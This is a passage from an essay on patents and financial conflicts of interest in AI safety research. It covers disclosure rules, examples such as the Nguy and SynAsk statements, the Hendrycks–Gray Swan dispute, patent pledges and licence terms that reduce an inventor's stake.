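Two analyses of AI papers count ties to industry, but neither counts patents or tests whether the ties made results more favourable. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15% to 20% of the papers with only academic affiliations acknowledged a company, for example for funding. Only three of the 10,772 papers had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Hagendorff and Meding searched for the phrases "conflict of interest" and "disclosure", so they could have missed statements headed "competing interests", but probably too few to change the overall finding.

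*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of them. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. The paper defines any company affiliation as a conflict, so it counts a company engineer with no patents but not a professor who owns the patent on the guardrail being tested.

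*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. From 1954, cigarette companies paid for academic research through what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

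Abdalla and Abdalla then looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 had. They could not determine the funding of another 118 professors, and they did not measure whether the money affected the findings. They call the tobacco analogy "polarizing and imperfect", since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and they do not claim that the companies set out to influence academics. They chose it partly because readers already distrust tobacco money and might look harder at technology money as a result.

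The tobacco case is a poor guide to a researcher testing their own patented guardrail. The cigarette companies shaped the evidence by choosing whom to fund and which questions to ask, while the inventor makes the decisions inside a single study. A closer analogy would be a company with patents on output filters funding academics who already preferred output filters. Even if every study were honest, the literature as a whole would still be skewed towards the company's method.

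### What this implies for patents in AI safety

None of these studies shows that holding a patent biases research on AI safety. Ahn and colleagues say their data, which cover one year of publications, cannot establish cause. Companies may seek out the investigators most likely to run a successful trial, and journals may be less willing to publish some kinds of negative trials than others.

Patents add a further complication because people tend to apply for them when a method already looks promising, so patented methods may get better results even if nobody is biased. Suppose inventors develop 100 guardrails, of which 50 really are better than existing ones. They patent 40 of the good ones and 10 of the others. Honest testers then examine all 100 and get positive results for 90% of the good guardrails and 10% of the others. That gives positive results for 37 of the 50 patented guardrails and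 13 of the 50 unpatented ones. The odds ratio is about 8, more than twice what Ahn and colleagues found.

A consultant is usually paid whatever the trial shows, while an inventor's royalties depend on people using the method, so a patent may create a stronger incentive to report favorable results. But a consultant may want to be hired again, and some inventors receive no royalties. The average effect of all financial ties on findings could therefore be too high or too low an estimate for any particular inventor.

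The most useful comparison would follow the education study and compare results for the same guardrail when its inventors test it and when outsiders do. That would remove the effect of promising methods attracting patents, though it would not show whether inventors got better results because of bias or because they had set the system up properly. Until there are enough of these comparisons, readers can reasonably expect some exaggeration from inventors who control their own tests. The size of that exaggeration is unknown, so dividing a guardrail's reported advantage by 1.7, the ratio for school programmes, would be false precision.

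### The case against presuming bias

Inventors usually know a system better than anyone else. They know which model it was built for and where to set the threshold, and an outsider who gets either wrong may report a failure that is weak evidence against the method. Inventors may also know its weak points and be able to devise harder attacks. The developer's role also matters in research on parenting and psychotherapy. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions* notes that a developer's involvement can help ensure that staff deliver a programme as intended. It also cites evidence that therapies look more effective when the developer is on the research team, especially if the developer trained or supervised the therapists. Better training could explain part of that, as could a wish to see the therapy succeed.

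People without a patent may also be biased. *A commentary on evidenced-based parenting programs*, a defence of the Triple P parenting programme, argues that developers' research need not be more biased than that of outsiders with their own theories to protect. *Quality of outcome data in total hip arthroplasty* found no systematic bias among the developers of hip implants, but found that several independent authors had skewed the literature. Competitors also have a stake. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of two diabetes drugs, found that a drug did worse when a competitor had sponsored the trial. In AI safety, an outsider testing a guardrail may sell a different one or have built a reputation on breaking guardrails.

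Rejecting every result from researchers with a financial stake would also discard much sound work. Suppose the worst case for the inventors, that bias caused the whole gap in Ahn and colleagues' data. Without that bias, the 132 trials with financial ties would have succeeded at the same 52% rate as the others, giving about 69 positive results instead of 103. A reader who ignored all 103 would discard about two results that would have been positive anyway for every one that bias had produced. With a safety method, that could mean failing to use a guardrail that works.

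There is some evidence that readers do not react this strongly. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a randomised experiment in which general practitioners read summaries of industry-funded drug trials. Some summaries disclosed only the funding, some also disclosed the authors' financial conflicts, and some disclosed neither. The experiment found no evidence that this information greatly affected the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. If readers of AI safety papers behave the same way, they are more likely to give an inventor's conflict of interest too little weight than too much.

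## Writing and checking the disclosure

Searching patent records takes time and can miss applications filed in the past 18 months. Researchers already know most of what a search could find about their own patents, so the simplest way for readers to learn of a patent stake is from the paper's competing-interests statement. What researchers must declare depends on which rules apply to them. The rules differ most over patents that are pending, have earned nothing or belong to a university, and many patents on new safety methods probably fit this description.

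### What journals require

Medicine has the most detailed requirements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes a disclosure form for medical papers. The version on the website of the Dutch medical journal NTvG has an item for royalties or licences, one for patents "planned, issued or pending", and one for leadership roles in other organisations. The word "planned" is especially useful because a researcher who intends to file a patent application next month has to report it, long before a patent search could find it. The items cover the past 36 months, except for the one on support for the paper itself.

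An older version, ICMJE's *Form for Disclosure of Potential Conflicts of Interest*, defines the stages a patent can reach. It counts a patent as licensed even if the licence earns no royalties. It counts royalties paid to either the author or the author's institution, so a university inventor cannot omit them just because the university collects the money.

The publisher Springer's policy, *Competing Interests*, instead covers patents and applications "whose value may be affected by publication of this manuscript". This can include a patent on something other than the method studied. Suppose a researcher holds a patent on output filters and publishes a test in which a rival's prompt filter fails. No claim in the patent covers the prompt filter, but the result could still make the patent more valuable. Springer sets no minimum amount for disclosure because it considers any figure arbitrary.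 It suggests that authors declare any interest that could embarrass them if it became public later.

Machine learning has had a weaker tradition of such statements, and Hagendorff and Meding found almost none in conference papers from the late 2010s.

### The US Public Health Service rule

The US federal rule *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It requires researchers to disclose "significant financial interests" to their institution, including those of a spouse or dependent children. The institution then decides whether any of these interests could directly and significantly affect the research. The rule was still in force in June 2026, according to *Policies of General Applicability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

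The best-known threshold is $5,000. For a publicly traded company, a researcher must disclose the interest when the past year's payments from the company and the current value of any shares in it total more than that. For a private company, the researcher must disclose payments above $5,000 and any shares at all.

The rule sets no dollar threshold for patents. A patent counts only "upon receipt of income", so one that has earned nothing does not count, however valuable it might become. The rule also excludes royalties that an institution pays to its current researchers, patents they have assigned to it, and agreements to share royalties from those patents. The table applies the rule and the ICMJE form to some common situations, assuming the patent relates to the researcher's work.

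| Researcher's position | Public Health Service rule | ICMJE form |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor on a pending application that the university owns | Nothing to disclose | Disclose the application |
| Receives $30,000 in royalties from the university where they work | Nothing to disclose | Disclose the patent and royalties |
| Receives the same royalties after moving to another university | Disclose | Disclose the patent and royalties |
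| Owns a patent personally and receives $2,000 from a licensee | Disclose | Disclose the patent and royalties |
| Inventor who holds shares in the private start-up that owns the patent | Disclose the shares | Disclose the patent |
| Inventor with an unpaid seat on the board of a foundation that owns the patent | Nothing to disclose | Disclose the patent and the board role |

The university researcher in the earlier example, whose expected gain from a good result was $20,000, would therefore never have to disclose the patent under the federal rule while employed there. The patent earns no income until a company licenses it, and after that the university pays the royalties.

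The exclusion makes some sense because a university already knows which patents it owns and what it pays its staff. But the university also gains from the patent, and the exclusion leaves readers uninformed. Institutions can set stricter requirements, which they must then follow. Some take a narrow view of patent income. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Disclosure Thresholds* applies the $5,000 threshold to this income and excludes unlicensed patents that earn nothing.

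The 1995 version of the rule was broader on this point. According to the government's explanation of the 2011 revision in the Federal Register (2011), it counted patents as significant financial interests whether or not they had earned income, though it excluded royalties from the researcher's own institution. The revision lowered the general threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, although some respondents had wanted $100 or zero. It also replaced expected payments over the next twelve months with actual payments over the previous twelve, which are easier to document. Counting past payments is sensible for consulting fees but works badly for a new patent, whose value lies almost entirely in the future.

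A companion rule for contracts, eCFR's *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), uses the same definitions and sets deadlines for disclosure. Researchers must disclose by the time their institution submits its proposal, update the disclosure every year and report a new interest within 30 days. If the institution discovers that someone failed to disclose a financial conflict of interest, it has 120 days to review whether the work done in the meantime was biased. This review is a stronger remedy than a journal correction, which usually adds only the missing information.

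### Reports posted outside journals

Many AI developers publish safety tests on their own websites, and some researchers post results only on forums. A journal's policy applies to this work only if they also submit it to the journal. The federal rule can apply to a private company, but only if the company seeks or receives Public Health Service money, and only to research that relates broadly to public health. Neither applies when a developer pays for its own test of a guardrail and publishes the results only on its website.

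The federal rule applies wherever the research is published. If a university group used an NIH grant to test a guardrail for a medical chatbot, its members would have to disclose their interests to the university even if they posted the results only on a forum. Readers might still not learn about those interests, because a public statement is just one of the conditions the university can impose. For grants, institutions must make some information about the conflicts of senior staff publicly accessible, but readers would need to know to look for it.

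Developers could disclose patent interests themselves by attaching a competing-interests statement to every safety report. Readers already know that a company wants its model to look safe, but they may not know that it has applied for a patent on the monitor it recommends to regulators, or that one of the report's authors would share in the income.

### What an adequate statement contains

A useful statement lets readers find the patent, see what it covers and judge whether the people with a stake in it could have affected the result. For the monitor in the earlier example, it might read as follows (all details are invented):

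> A.B. and C.D. are the inventors on US patent application 00/000,000, "Monitoring the actions of AI agents", filed in March 2025 and still pending. Northfield University owns the application, has granted no licences and is negotiating with one company. We believe that claims 1 to 4, as published, cover the monitor we tested, and that claim 7 covers one of the two rival monitors. A.B. and C.D. would each receive one sixth of any royalties and have received nothing so far. A.B. designed the monitor and fixed its alarm threshold before testing began. E.F. chose the test cases, ran the held-out test and analysed the results. A.B. and C.D. did not see the test cases until E.F. had finished. E.F. has no stake in the patent. No author has shares in the prospective licensee or receives payments from it.

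The last part is probably the rarest, and it is the most informative because two studies with identical patent stakes could differ in whether the inventor chose the test cases or never saw them. The sentence about the rival monitor is also easy to forget. If the patent covers both methods, its owner could earn royalties whichever performs better, and the inventors have less reason to favour their own.

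A patent owner's lawyers may object to a statement of which claims cover the method, because an opponent could cite it in a later dispute over the patent's scope. Authors can reduce that risk by saying what they believed the claims covered on a given date, or by describing the claimed invention in plain language. If the application is not yet public, its number still lets readers look up the claims later.

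Authors should also disclose a patent interest when the owner is a charity. COPE, an organisation that advises journal editors, discussed a paper by employees of a non-profit institute that had applied for a patent on a new use for a drug. It advised that the authors should have declared a conflict of interest. The proposed wording named the institute's application, its existing patents on other uses of the drug and the author who was an inventor on those patents.

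### Thomson Nguy's pending patents

*Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?* (Nguy, October 2026) raises a similar question about a foundation. Nguy tested whether an AI agent could tell which actions its policies allow by comparing vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the meaning of each action and policy. In the last of four studies, a filter first selected the policies that applied to an action. A model then judged whether the action complied with each policy, using the angle and distance between the two vectors and their dot product (which depends on both angle and length). Finally, a fixed rule determined whether the agent should act, hold back or send the case for review. Cases went to review if no relevant policy remained, or if any judgement was ambiguous or had a confidence below 70%.

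On this artificial test, the filter used simple word matching to find every relevant policy and cut the typical number of policies to check by 97.7%. But the complete system sent all 2,304 test actions for review, which was correct for only 840 of them (36.5%). It should have allowed 672 of the others and stopped the remaining 792. The system avoided permitting forbidden actions only because it sent everything for review, and Nguy describes the result as a failure.

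In his competing-interests statement, Nguy declares that he founded the company InflectAI and is an inventor on pending patent applications "concerning reflexic drift measurement and governance". He has assigned them to The Seldon Reflex Foundation, where he has a governing role. He also warns that the licence for the study's published materials gives no rights under the foundation's patents. The statement omits the application numbers, the patent claims, and whether the foundation pays him or has licensed the patents to InflectAI.

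The stake is hard to interpret without the patent claims. If they cover the combination of measurements that failed, Nguy published evidence against his own invention, which would be a good reason to trust the finding. But he then proposes a different approach, a "consequence graph" that connects who is acting, on what authority, under which conditions and with what effects. He writes that judgement in AI agents requires such a graph, but acknowledges that none of the four studies tested one. If the pending claims cover the graph, the failure of the first approach could help the patent. The applications might also cover both approaches, or neither.

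The paper's own mathematics shows how much the wording of a claim could matter. Suppose one scales both vectors to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine and dot-product measures of drift both become 1 − c, and the squared distance becomes 2(1 − c). Adding the three with weights α, β and γ gives

α(1 − c) + 2β(1 − c) + γ(1 − c) = (α + 2β + γ)(1 − c)

If no weight is negative and at least one is positive, this score ranks actions exactly as the angle alone would. A competitor could therefore easily avoid a patent claim that required all three measures by calculating only the angle. A claim on the angle alone would be much more valuable. (Nguy's experiments used unscaled vectors, for which the measures do differ.) If the disclosure gave the application number, readers could check the claim's wording once the application was public.

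### The SynAsk correction

The researchers who published a 2025 paper on SynAsk, a chemistry tool built on a large language model, faced the same disclosure problem, although SynAsk is not a safety method. In October 2026, after discussions with the journal's editors, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) expanded the paper's conflict-of-interest statement in *Correction*. The new statement gives the number and title of a Chinese patent application. It also says that one author founded the company AIChemEco, is its chief scientist and holds shares in it, and that five other authors work there. The company developed and operates SynAsk, and provided staff, software and computing for the study. The publisher, the Royal Society of Chemistry, apologised for the errors.

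| Element | Nguy | SynAsk correction |
|---|---|---|
| Number | None | Chinese application 202410714040.6 |
| Status | Pending | Described only as an application |
| Inventors | Nguy, with no mention of others | "We", without names |
| Owner | The Seldon Reflex Foundation | AIChemEco "owns or controls" intellectual property related to SynAsk, but the application's owner is not explicit |
| Licences | No patent licences mentioned | None mentioned |
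| Claims that cover the tested system | None identified | None identified, though the title indicates the subject |
| Financial shares | None mentioned | The founder has equity, of unstated size |
| Work done by people with a stake | Nguy is the sole author and directed the research | The company's contributions, but not each author's part |

The SynAsk statement is better on company ties and much easier to check, but it is ambiguous about the patent. "We have a patent application" could refer to all eight authors, yet the statement ends by declaring no competing interests for the "other authors", meaning the two who are neither the founder nor employees. If either of them is an inventor, the two sentences conflict. Naming the inventors would have avoided the problem.

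### When authors leave an interest out

Authors sometimes fail to declare patents. A search of patent records for 79 molecular biology papers published in *Nature* in the first half of 2005 found seven that declared no financial interests although their authors had applied for patents based on the research or closely related to it. Only four of the 79 declared any financial interests. These figures are old and come from a field where patents are common, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in AI safety. But they show that a statement of no competing interests is weak evidence that there is no patent.

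The best-documented example in AI policy concerns company ties. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen authors argued that strong regulation should rest on strong evidence of risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the article did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect.

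In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had affiliations beyond the universities listed, and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so Casper and colleagues still considered the conflicts undisclosed. They also described the ties as "conveniently hidden", but an omission does not show intent to hide them. A prominent researcher may assume everyone already knows about their company, but policymakers who read the article may not know, and naming the companies would have taken one sentence.

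Editors can prevent some omissions by asking specific questions. An author whose university owns a patent, or whose application has earned nothing, may honestly answer no when asked about financial conflicts. It is better to ask whether any author or author's employer has filed, or plans to file, a patent application on the tested method or any method compared with it, regardless of who owns the application or whether it has earned money. The editor or a reviewer can then check the answer against patent databases.

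### Whether disclosure helps readers

A complete disclosure can still fail if readers do not know how much to adjust for it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and their suggestions were too high. When the researchers told the estimators about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated even more. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

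Cain and his co-authors suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed their interests. In a 2013 experiment, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure neither helped nor hurt, because deception and mistrust were about as common with it as without it.

Both experiments differ from a published safety test. Participants had little information besides the advice, whereas readers of a paper can examine the method and sometimes the code. An inventor also has a reputation to protect. But an inventor who has declared a patent might similarly feel less need to choose a demanding comparison. A reader told only that "the authors have a patent" cannot tell how much to discount an 85% success rate. Disclosing the inventor's role in the study gives that reader something more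 concrete to assess.

### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026, philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter, mainly in response to AI companies, asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. O'Connor said in an interview excerpted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) that industry and philosophy had become much more closely connected over the previous five years. The debate is relevant to AI safety because philosophers also write about which risks matter and what counts as a safe system.

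*An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (Leiter Reports, 2026) proposes that authors disclose any potential conflict that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Its financial examples are employment, consulting, research funding and investments. It does not list patents, but the general wording would cover a relevant one. The non-financial examples include unpaid consulting, close personal relationships with a company's employees, and free access to data or models. Access may be particularly important in AI safety, since a researcher who depends on a company for access to an unreleased model has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

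O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, warn that companies can skew a field by choosing which questions to fund, as the tobacco industry did. A company might, for instance, fund work on how social media users spread misinformation and neglect the platforms' role. About 170 people had signed the letter when the article appeared.

Several philosophers replied that disclosure has drawbacks. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, worried that long forms would discourage people with industry ties from submitting papers. He asked whether a researcher would have to list every conference trip that someone else had paid for, and warned that readers could use the information unfairly. O'Connor answered that inconvenience should not stop researchers from disclosing possible industry influence. Callender pointed out that drug companies had used lavish trips to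 win over doctors, but accepted that each field would have to keep working out what to include.

Lin's objection is much weaker for patents. Inventors normally know about their applications because they have to help prepare them, and a short statement can identify each one by number. Someone at a large company might have dozens of patents, but they need to list only those related to the study.

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar (2026) supports disclosure of industry funding, because even a reader who can follow every step of an argument cannot see which objections the author chose to ignore. But he thinks the letter goes too far in asking about personal relationships and seeking disclosures for papers already published. He also argues that the larger bias in philosophy runs against AI, since journals and funders reward people for finding problems with it, so a few enthusiasts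 with industry money might make the literature more balanced. Callender replied that even a small amount of biased work can do great harm, as when a handful of scientists cast doubt on climate change.

Kumar is right that careers can depend on finding danger as well as finding safety, which is a reason to ask critics about their interests too. An inventor's patent is still just as relevant, because readers cannot assume that opposite biases in a literature will cancel out in the study they are reading.

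Kumar mainly fears that disclosure will lead journals to refuse papers from authors who have industry money. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether such measures would follow. Callender answered that the letter called for "transparency, not disassociation", though he personally thought that cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco. Excluding researchers who hold patents on safety methods would be especially harmful, because it would silence many of the people who understand those methods best. Authors who expect to be rejected for declaring a patent would also have a reason not to declare it.

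Confidentiality agreements are harder to deal with. One commenter asked how a researcher who has promised a company secrecy could make a disclosure, and nobody in the discussion answered. A contract for a time kept the makers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from revealing that OpenAI had funded it. A researcher can avoid this problem by refusing to sign an agreement that forbids naming the funder or revealing that a patent application exists, even if the technical details must stay secret.

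Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested that each researcher keep a public register of interests and refer to it in their papers. This would suit patents well, because their status changes after a paper appears. A pending application may become a patent with narrower claims, or a company may take a licence. The inventor could record the change in one place instead of asking several journals for corrections, although each paper would still need to state what the inventor did in the study.

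## Funding, ownership and licence terms that shrink the stake

Researchers, their employers and their funders can change funding, ownership and licence terms so that less money depends on a study's result, whereas disclosing a patent stake does not reduce it. The options range from giving up some royalties to giving up the patent, and they work best if they take effect before the study begins. A researcher who waives royalties only after seeing the data has already chosen the threat to test, the comparison and the pass mark while standing to gain from the result.

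### Waiving or capping royalties

An inventor can accept a cap on royalties or give them up entirely. The university researcher in the earlier example expected to gain $20,000 from a good result on a patented monitor. Capping the researcher's total royalties at $50,000 would reduce that expected gain to $7,500. A cap makes a bigger difference when a regulator might make the method compulsory. That possibility raised the expected gain to almost $180,000, and the same cap would cut it to about $8,300.

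A complete waiver ends the researcher's royalty income, but the licensee still pays royalties. If the university keeps the researcher's share, its expected gain rises from $40,000 to $60,000, and it may also be responsible for reviewing the conflict. It might also spend the money on the researcher's laboratory, so it is better to send the share to an unrelated department or an outside charity. The university can enforce the waiver because it distributes the royalties. The researcher still gets credit if the monitor works, and keeps any shares in a company that licenses it.

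### Promising not to sue

A patent owner can go further and publicly pledge not to enforce a patent against some or all users. Users who can rely on the pledge need no licence, so neither the owner nor the inventor earns royalties from them. Contreras (2015), a legal scholar, cites Tesla's 2014 promise not to sue anyone who used its technology in good faith. Contreras thinks the law should enforce only some pledges, and proposes a public registry, with government incentives to use it, so that companies know which pledges they can trust.

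England's High Court was the first court to examine such a promise closely, in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024). In October 2020 the drug company Moderna had said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against makers of pandemic vaccines "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it limited the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and it later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. The judge ruled that the original statement amounted to consent, so the two companies had been free to use the patents for those 17 months. But Moderna was entitled to withdraw its consent, and did not owe them notice when it did.

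Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna's pledge had become a binding contract. The judge disagreed, because Moderna had made no offer and the companies had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. They also conceded that they had not relied on the pledge when making their vaccine. A developer that redesigned its product because of a pledge might have a stronger case. The judge read US law as allowing an owner to retract a waiver only until the other side has materially changed its position. But he also concluded that a temporary promise like Moderna's was not a waiver, and American courts need not follow him on either point.

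A revocable pledge postpones the financial stake more than it removes it, because the owner could let a safety method spread for free, helped by favourable studies, and start charging once developers depended on it. An irrevocable pledge avoids this. Crouch's *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?* gives the example of IBM, which in 2005 irrevocably promised not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software. An owner who makes such a promise gives up licence income from everyone it covers. An inventor whose employer owns the patent cannot make the promise alone.

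### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only "defensively". It announced the pledge on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). The version in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) has a later date, but its main sentence matches the one lawyers quoted that October. The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

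Defensive pledges commonly exclude people who sue the owner. OpenAI's wording is broader than necessary because it covers any "claim", not just patent claims. Read literally, it would remove protection from a newspaper that sued over copyright. The exception for harm is broader still. The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that it could cover any competitor, or even a fair critic. On that reading, a researcher who published a way around OpenAI's guardrail could lose protection just as they began building a better one. A court might well reject that reading, but the pledge provides little basis for argument because it does not define "defensively" or "harm", as Crouch points out.

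Lawyers also doubt that the pledge binds OpenAI. MBHB considers it a website aspiration that OpenAI can change or withdraw at any time and that probably would not bind a company that bought the patents. It also thinks the pledge would be no defence in court. That may be too pessimistic, at least in Britain, where Moderna's statement protected its rivals until Moderna withdrew it. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025), a journal article that applies the Moderna ruling to OpenAI, finds that the pledge's broad conditions and lack of a stated duration make it hard for others to rely on. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, adds that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

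OpenAI gave up little when it made the pledge, as MBHB found only 11 granted US patents at the time. The portfolio has since grown to 140 patents and applications worldwide in 2026, 46 of them granted, according to GreyB's *OpenAI Patents*. Some attorneys told Bloomberg Law that the pledge could mean OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits from competitors and firms that exist to enforce patents.

The pledge changes very little for an OpenAI employee testing a guardrail the company has patented, because corporate inventors rarely receive royalties anyway. The employer still benefits if the guardrail does well, and the pledge explicitly preserves the patent's value in a countersuit.

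### Open licences that include patents

A licence attached to released code gives users firmer rights than a pledge. Under the Apache License 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, each contributor grants users a free and generally irrevocable licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contributed code would infringe. Users lose this patent licence if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the same software. The popular MIT licence, however, does not mention patents, and version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, often used for papers and datasets, expressly excludes them.

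Users can raise an Apache licence as a defence if the patent owner sues. But the licence covers the released software, so a company that writes its own version of the method may still need permission. Large AI developers are the most likely to write their own version, so the owner could release the code and still hope for royalties from the richest customers. To remove this part of the stake, the owner has to license the patent for every implementation.

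Researchers can license only the rights they hold. If a university owns the patent on a monitor, the inventor cannot license the patent by posting the code under an Apache licence unless the university agrees. Readers should therefore check that the patent owner, not just the author, has granted the licence.

### Giving the patent to a foundation

Transferring the patent to a foundation ends the inventor's ownership and can end the royalties too. But a board seat, a salary or a say over licences would preserve part of the stake, so a clean transfer includes none of these. The foundation also needs to treat a company owned by the inventor like any other licence applicant.

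The foundation's directors have to follow its charter, and in the United States a state attorney general can act if they misuse charitable assets. The inventor gives up both future income and control. Someone who patented a powerful monitoring technique to keep it away from reckless users would have to trust the foundation to refuse them a licence.

### Selling or surrendering the interest

Selling the stake for a fixed price before the study gives the researcher the same amount whatever the study finds. Suppose the university researcher would receive $24,000 in royalties after a good result and $4,000 after a bad one, and thinks the two are equally likely. The expected royalties are then $14,000. If a buyer paid that much for the researcher's share before the study, the researcher would lose nothing on average and would no longer earn more if the monitor passed. Buyers may offer less for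 an untested method, in which case the researcher would lose the difference.

A researcher who sells a patent share still has a stake if the price includes a bonus linked to later sales, or if the researcher can buy the share back. The buyer also acquires an interest in the study's result, which is a problem if the buyer is funding the study.

Only giving up the patent ends the financial stake of everyone who might earn royalties from it. The owner can abandon an application, stop paying the fees that keep a patent in force, or formally dedicate a US patent to the public. Dedication is the clearest choice, since owners can sometimes revive a patent that lapsed over unpaid fees. A published application still helps prevent others from patenting the same method. But the owner can no longer use the patent as leverage in future lawsuits, and the researcher's reputation is still tied to the method.

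### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A 2024 dispute in California shows the uses and limits of divestment, although it concerned equity rather than a patent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large AI models. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools and launched publicly in July, two weeks after he testified for the bill.

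That month, the technology publication Pirate Wires argued that this could be a significant conflict of interest, because the bill would have required outside audits of large models and Hendrycks might profit from a market he had helped create. It also argued that the lobbying group had in effect written the bill. Nathan Calvin, the group's senior policy counsel, had described its role as technical advice and said that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and his staff made the final decisions.

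Hendrycks replied that the audits would mainly check whether companies had done what they said they would, as an accounting firm might, and would not judge the quality of their testing. He said Gray Swan did not intend to offer audits and that, as an adviser, he took no part in any such work. Pirate Wires answered that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to produce the evidence the auditors would check. This is a fair point about his financial interest, but not evidence that it influenced his support for the bill. Hendrycks had been warning publicly about the dangers of AI well before Gray Swan launched.

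Later that month Hendrycks announced that he was giving up his equity in Gray Swan and would continue as an unpaid adviser. This addressed the main financial objection, and could have cost him a lot of money if the company succeeded. He was still connected to the company as an adviser and founder, however, and giving up the equity after his testimony could not change the interests he held when he testified. Selling or giving up the shares before the campaign began would have been simpler to explain.

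### University inventions and the Bayh-Dole Act

Funders can influence a researcher's stake before an invention exists. In the United States, the *Bayh-Dole Act* (1980) lets universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses choose to keep ownership of inventions they make with federal money. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Act does not by itself transfer an invention from the researcher to the university, so the university still needs an assignment from the researcher.

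A non-profit owner must share royalties with the inventor, although the statute sets no minimum share. It must spend the rest, after expenses, on scientific research or education. A university researcher who develops a monitor with a federal grant may therefore acquire a patent stake without asking for one. If the university does not want the patent, the agency may let the inventor keep the rights. Keeping them would triple the researcher's expected gain in the example.

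Other parts of the Act reduce the stake or make it easier to find. The government receives an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the invention, so a monitor used only by federal agencies might earn its inventor nothing. A US patent on the invention must state that the government supported the work, which helps a reader connect it to a grant. In exceptional circumstances, an agency can restrict the university's right to ownership if that would better serve the Act's aims. An agency could try to use this power to keep an important safety method open to everyone, but it would have to justify this in writing.

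The Act also restricts transfers to foundations. A non-profit owner needs the agency's approval to assign a US patent, unless the recipient's main functions include managing inventions. A new foundation set up to promote AI safety might not qualify for this exception.

### What AI safety funders require

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI under control. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the first round supported work in eight countries and that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also gave support. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the programme as closed to new applications. DSIT, the government department responsible for the programme, publishes a sample contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*.

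ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. Its *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) ask applicants which intellectual property they will rely on and whether they see any conflicts of interest. This is a good time to ask, because the agency can still change the project. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) sets out the terms for successful applicants.

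| Term | Alignment Project (DSIT) | ARIA | US federal grant to a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of new inventions | Grant recipient | Grant recipient, or its researchers if that is its policy | University, if it chooses |
| Inventor's position | Left to the recipient | A chance to negotiate for the rights before outside companies | A share of royalties |
| Funder's licence or income | Free licence to support other projects, which it can pass on to others | An extra 25% of the recipient's income from the invention in some cases involving non-UK organisations | Free licence for government use |
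| Conflicts of interest | No activity that could conflict with duties under the grant, and procedures to manage bias | Prompt reporting, and possible termination if the parties cannot resolve the conflict | Depends on the agency, such as the Public Health Service rule |

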